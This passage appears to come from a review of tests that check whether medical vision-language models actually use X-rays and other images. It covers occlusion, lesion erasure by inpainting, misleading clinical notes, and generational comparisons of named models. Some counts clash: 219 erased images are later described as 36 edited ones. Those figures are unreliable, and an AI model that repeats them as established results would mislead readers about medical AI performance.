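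A model's confidence does not help identify which answers depend on the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 99.7% for correct answers that did not change.

*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) applies occlusion to models that write reports. They added CheXpert labels to the boxes in MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, so that they could cover one disease at a time and label the new report. They call it a direct shortcut if the report still mentions a disease after its region is covered, and a contextual shortcut if covering one disease makes the model miss another that is still visible. The contextual test would expose a model that detects pneumonia only through effusions, as in the earlier example. The eight models tested differed widely, and those with the best report scores on unaltered images did not always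 depend most on the right region, so a report score can't replace this test. The direct-shortcut measure also has the problems of the black rectangle, since a report that still mentions an effusion may be describing fluid outside the box.

### Erasing the finding

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026) replaces the rectangle with inpainting, in which software fills the area of the lesion with plausible tissue. A control edit fills an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. The score is the share of erased images on which the model no longer reports the finding, minus the same share for the control edits. If a model drops the finding on 60 of 100 erased images and on 12 of 100 control images, the score is 0.48. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or if it drops the finding whenever it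 detects editing.

Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, were correct on 83% to 89% of the images that still contained the lesion, but reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the 219 images from which it had been erased. Their scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. The images include colonoscopy, ultrasound, MRI and CT as well as chest X-rays. The three models named above each reported at least 31% of the erased lesions in every type of image.

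Specialists judged only 20 of the 36 edited images to be free of the erased finding, so a model that still reported it on the other 16 may have been right. On the 20 accepted images, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%), though these images could still contain indirect signs of disease. The radiologist also reported findings on 5 of 29 ordinary images labeled as having none, so the labels are not perfect either.

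The researchers trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from the same patient with a polyp in only one frame, it did no better than its base model. The test is therefore much less useful once developers train on it.

### Text that contradicts the image

A model may use the X-ray when it has no other information but disregard it when a note disagrees. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models on 240 MIMIC-CXR cases. Each model first chose one of 12 labels from the image alone. It then answered again with added information that either agreed with the image or pointed to a different label that a radiologist had picked as plausible. The table shows how often misleading information overturned a correct image-only answer, averaged over the models.

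| Misleading information | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% |
| Indication | 45.6% |
| Arrow pointing at the wrong place | 61.7% |
| Earlier X-ray from another patient | 35.7% |

When misleading text overturned an answer, the model chose the label the text suggested 74.6% of the time, compared with 17.6% for misleading images. Text seems to pull models towards a particular answer, while misleading images mostly change the answer to something other than the suggested label. The comparison is not quite even, because nobody checked whether the models could recognise the suggested finding in the misleading images.

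The overturn rates need to be compared with a high baseline. Even information that agreed with the image overturned 28.8% of correct answers on average, and an arrow pointing at the true finding overturned 42.4%. The models' image-only accuracy was low, between 8.3% and 35.8%. Random guessing among 12 labels gives 8.3%, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

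GPT-5.5 was among the better models, scoring 30.4% from the image alone. A correct preliminary note raised its score to 70.8%, and a misleading one lowered it to 10.8%. In a small trial, warning GPT-5.5 about possible conflicts made the drop smaller, so its size depends partly on the prompt.

### Whether newer models use the image more

Many of these results come from small or older models, so the problem may be disappearing. The figures that Asadi and colleagues publish for two generations of Gemini give some support to this idea. The table shows accuracy on a microscopy benchmark and on a set of clinical exam questions with images.

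| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | Gemini 3 Pro, no image | Gemini 3 Pro, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 44.9% | 63.5% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2% | 65.9% | 37.9% | 77.8% |

The newer model gained about twice as much from the image, 37 and 40 points compared with 19 and 17. It may have scored lower without images partly because it declined to answer more often, which would also be an improvement. Gu and colleagues also found that scores on their stress tests rose from one generation of models to the next, although they call the gains modest.

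Models may also have become better at noticing when an image is blank or missing. In the study of erased lesions, the researchers showed the nine commercial models a plain grey image for 183 of the cases. None reported a finding, and all asked for a better image, whereas the 2025 models often described images that did not exist. The comparison favours the newer models, because only the later test's prompt offered a request for a better image as a possible answer.

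The reply is weaker on whether the answer follows the specific finding, which matters most for a radiology score. When lesions were erased from the images, the same nine models still reported roughly half of them, and newer versions were not consistently better. Gemini 4 Argon reported fewer erased lesions than Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.1% versus 51.6%), but GPT-6.1 Sol reported more than GPT-6 Sol (58.9% versus 51.6%). Raising the image resolution or the amount of reasoning did not solve the problem for the three models tested with those changes.

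These figures combine several types of image. For chest X-rays, swapping in an image with the opposite label would be a cleaner test because it needs no editing. Lotfinia and colleagues left out commercial models because their confidence analysis required token probabilities. The swaps need only the model's answers, so an evaluator could run them on any model that accepts an X-ray and a question.
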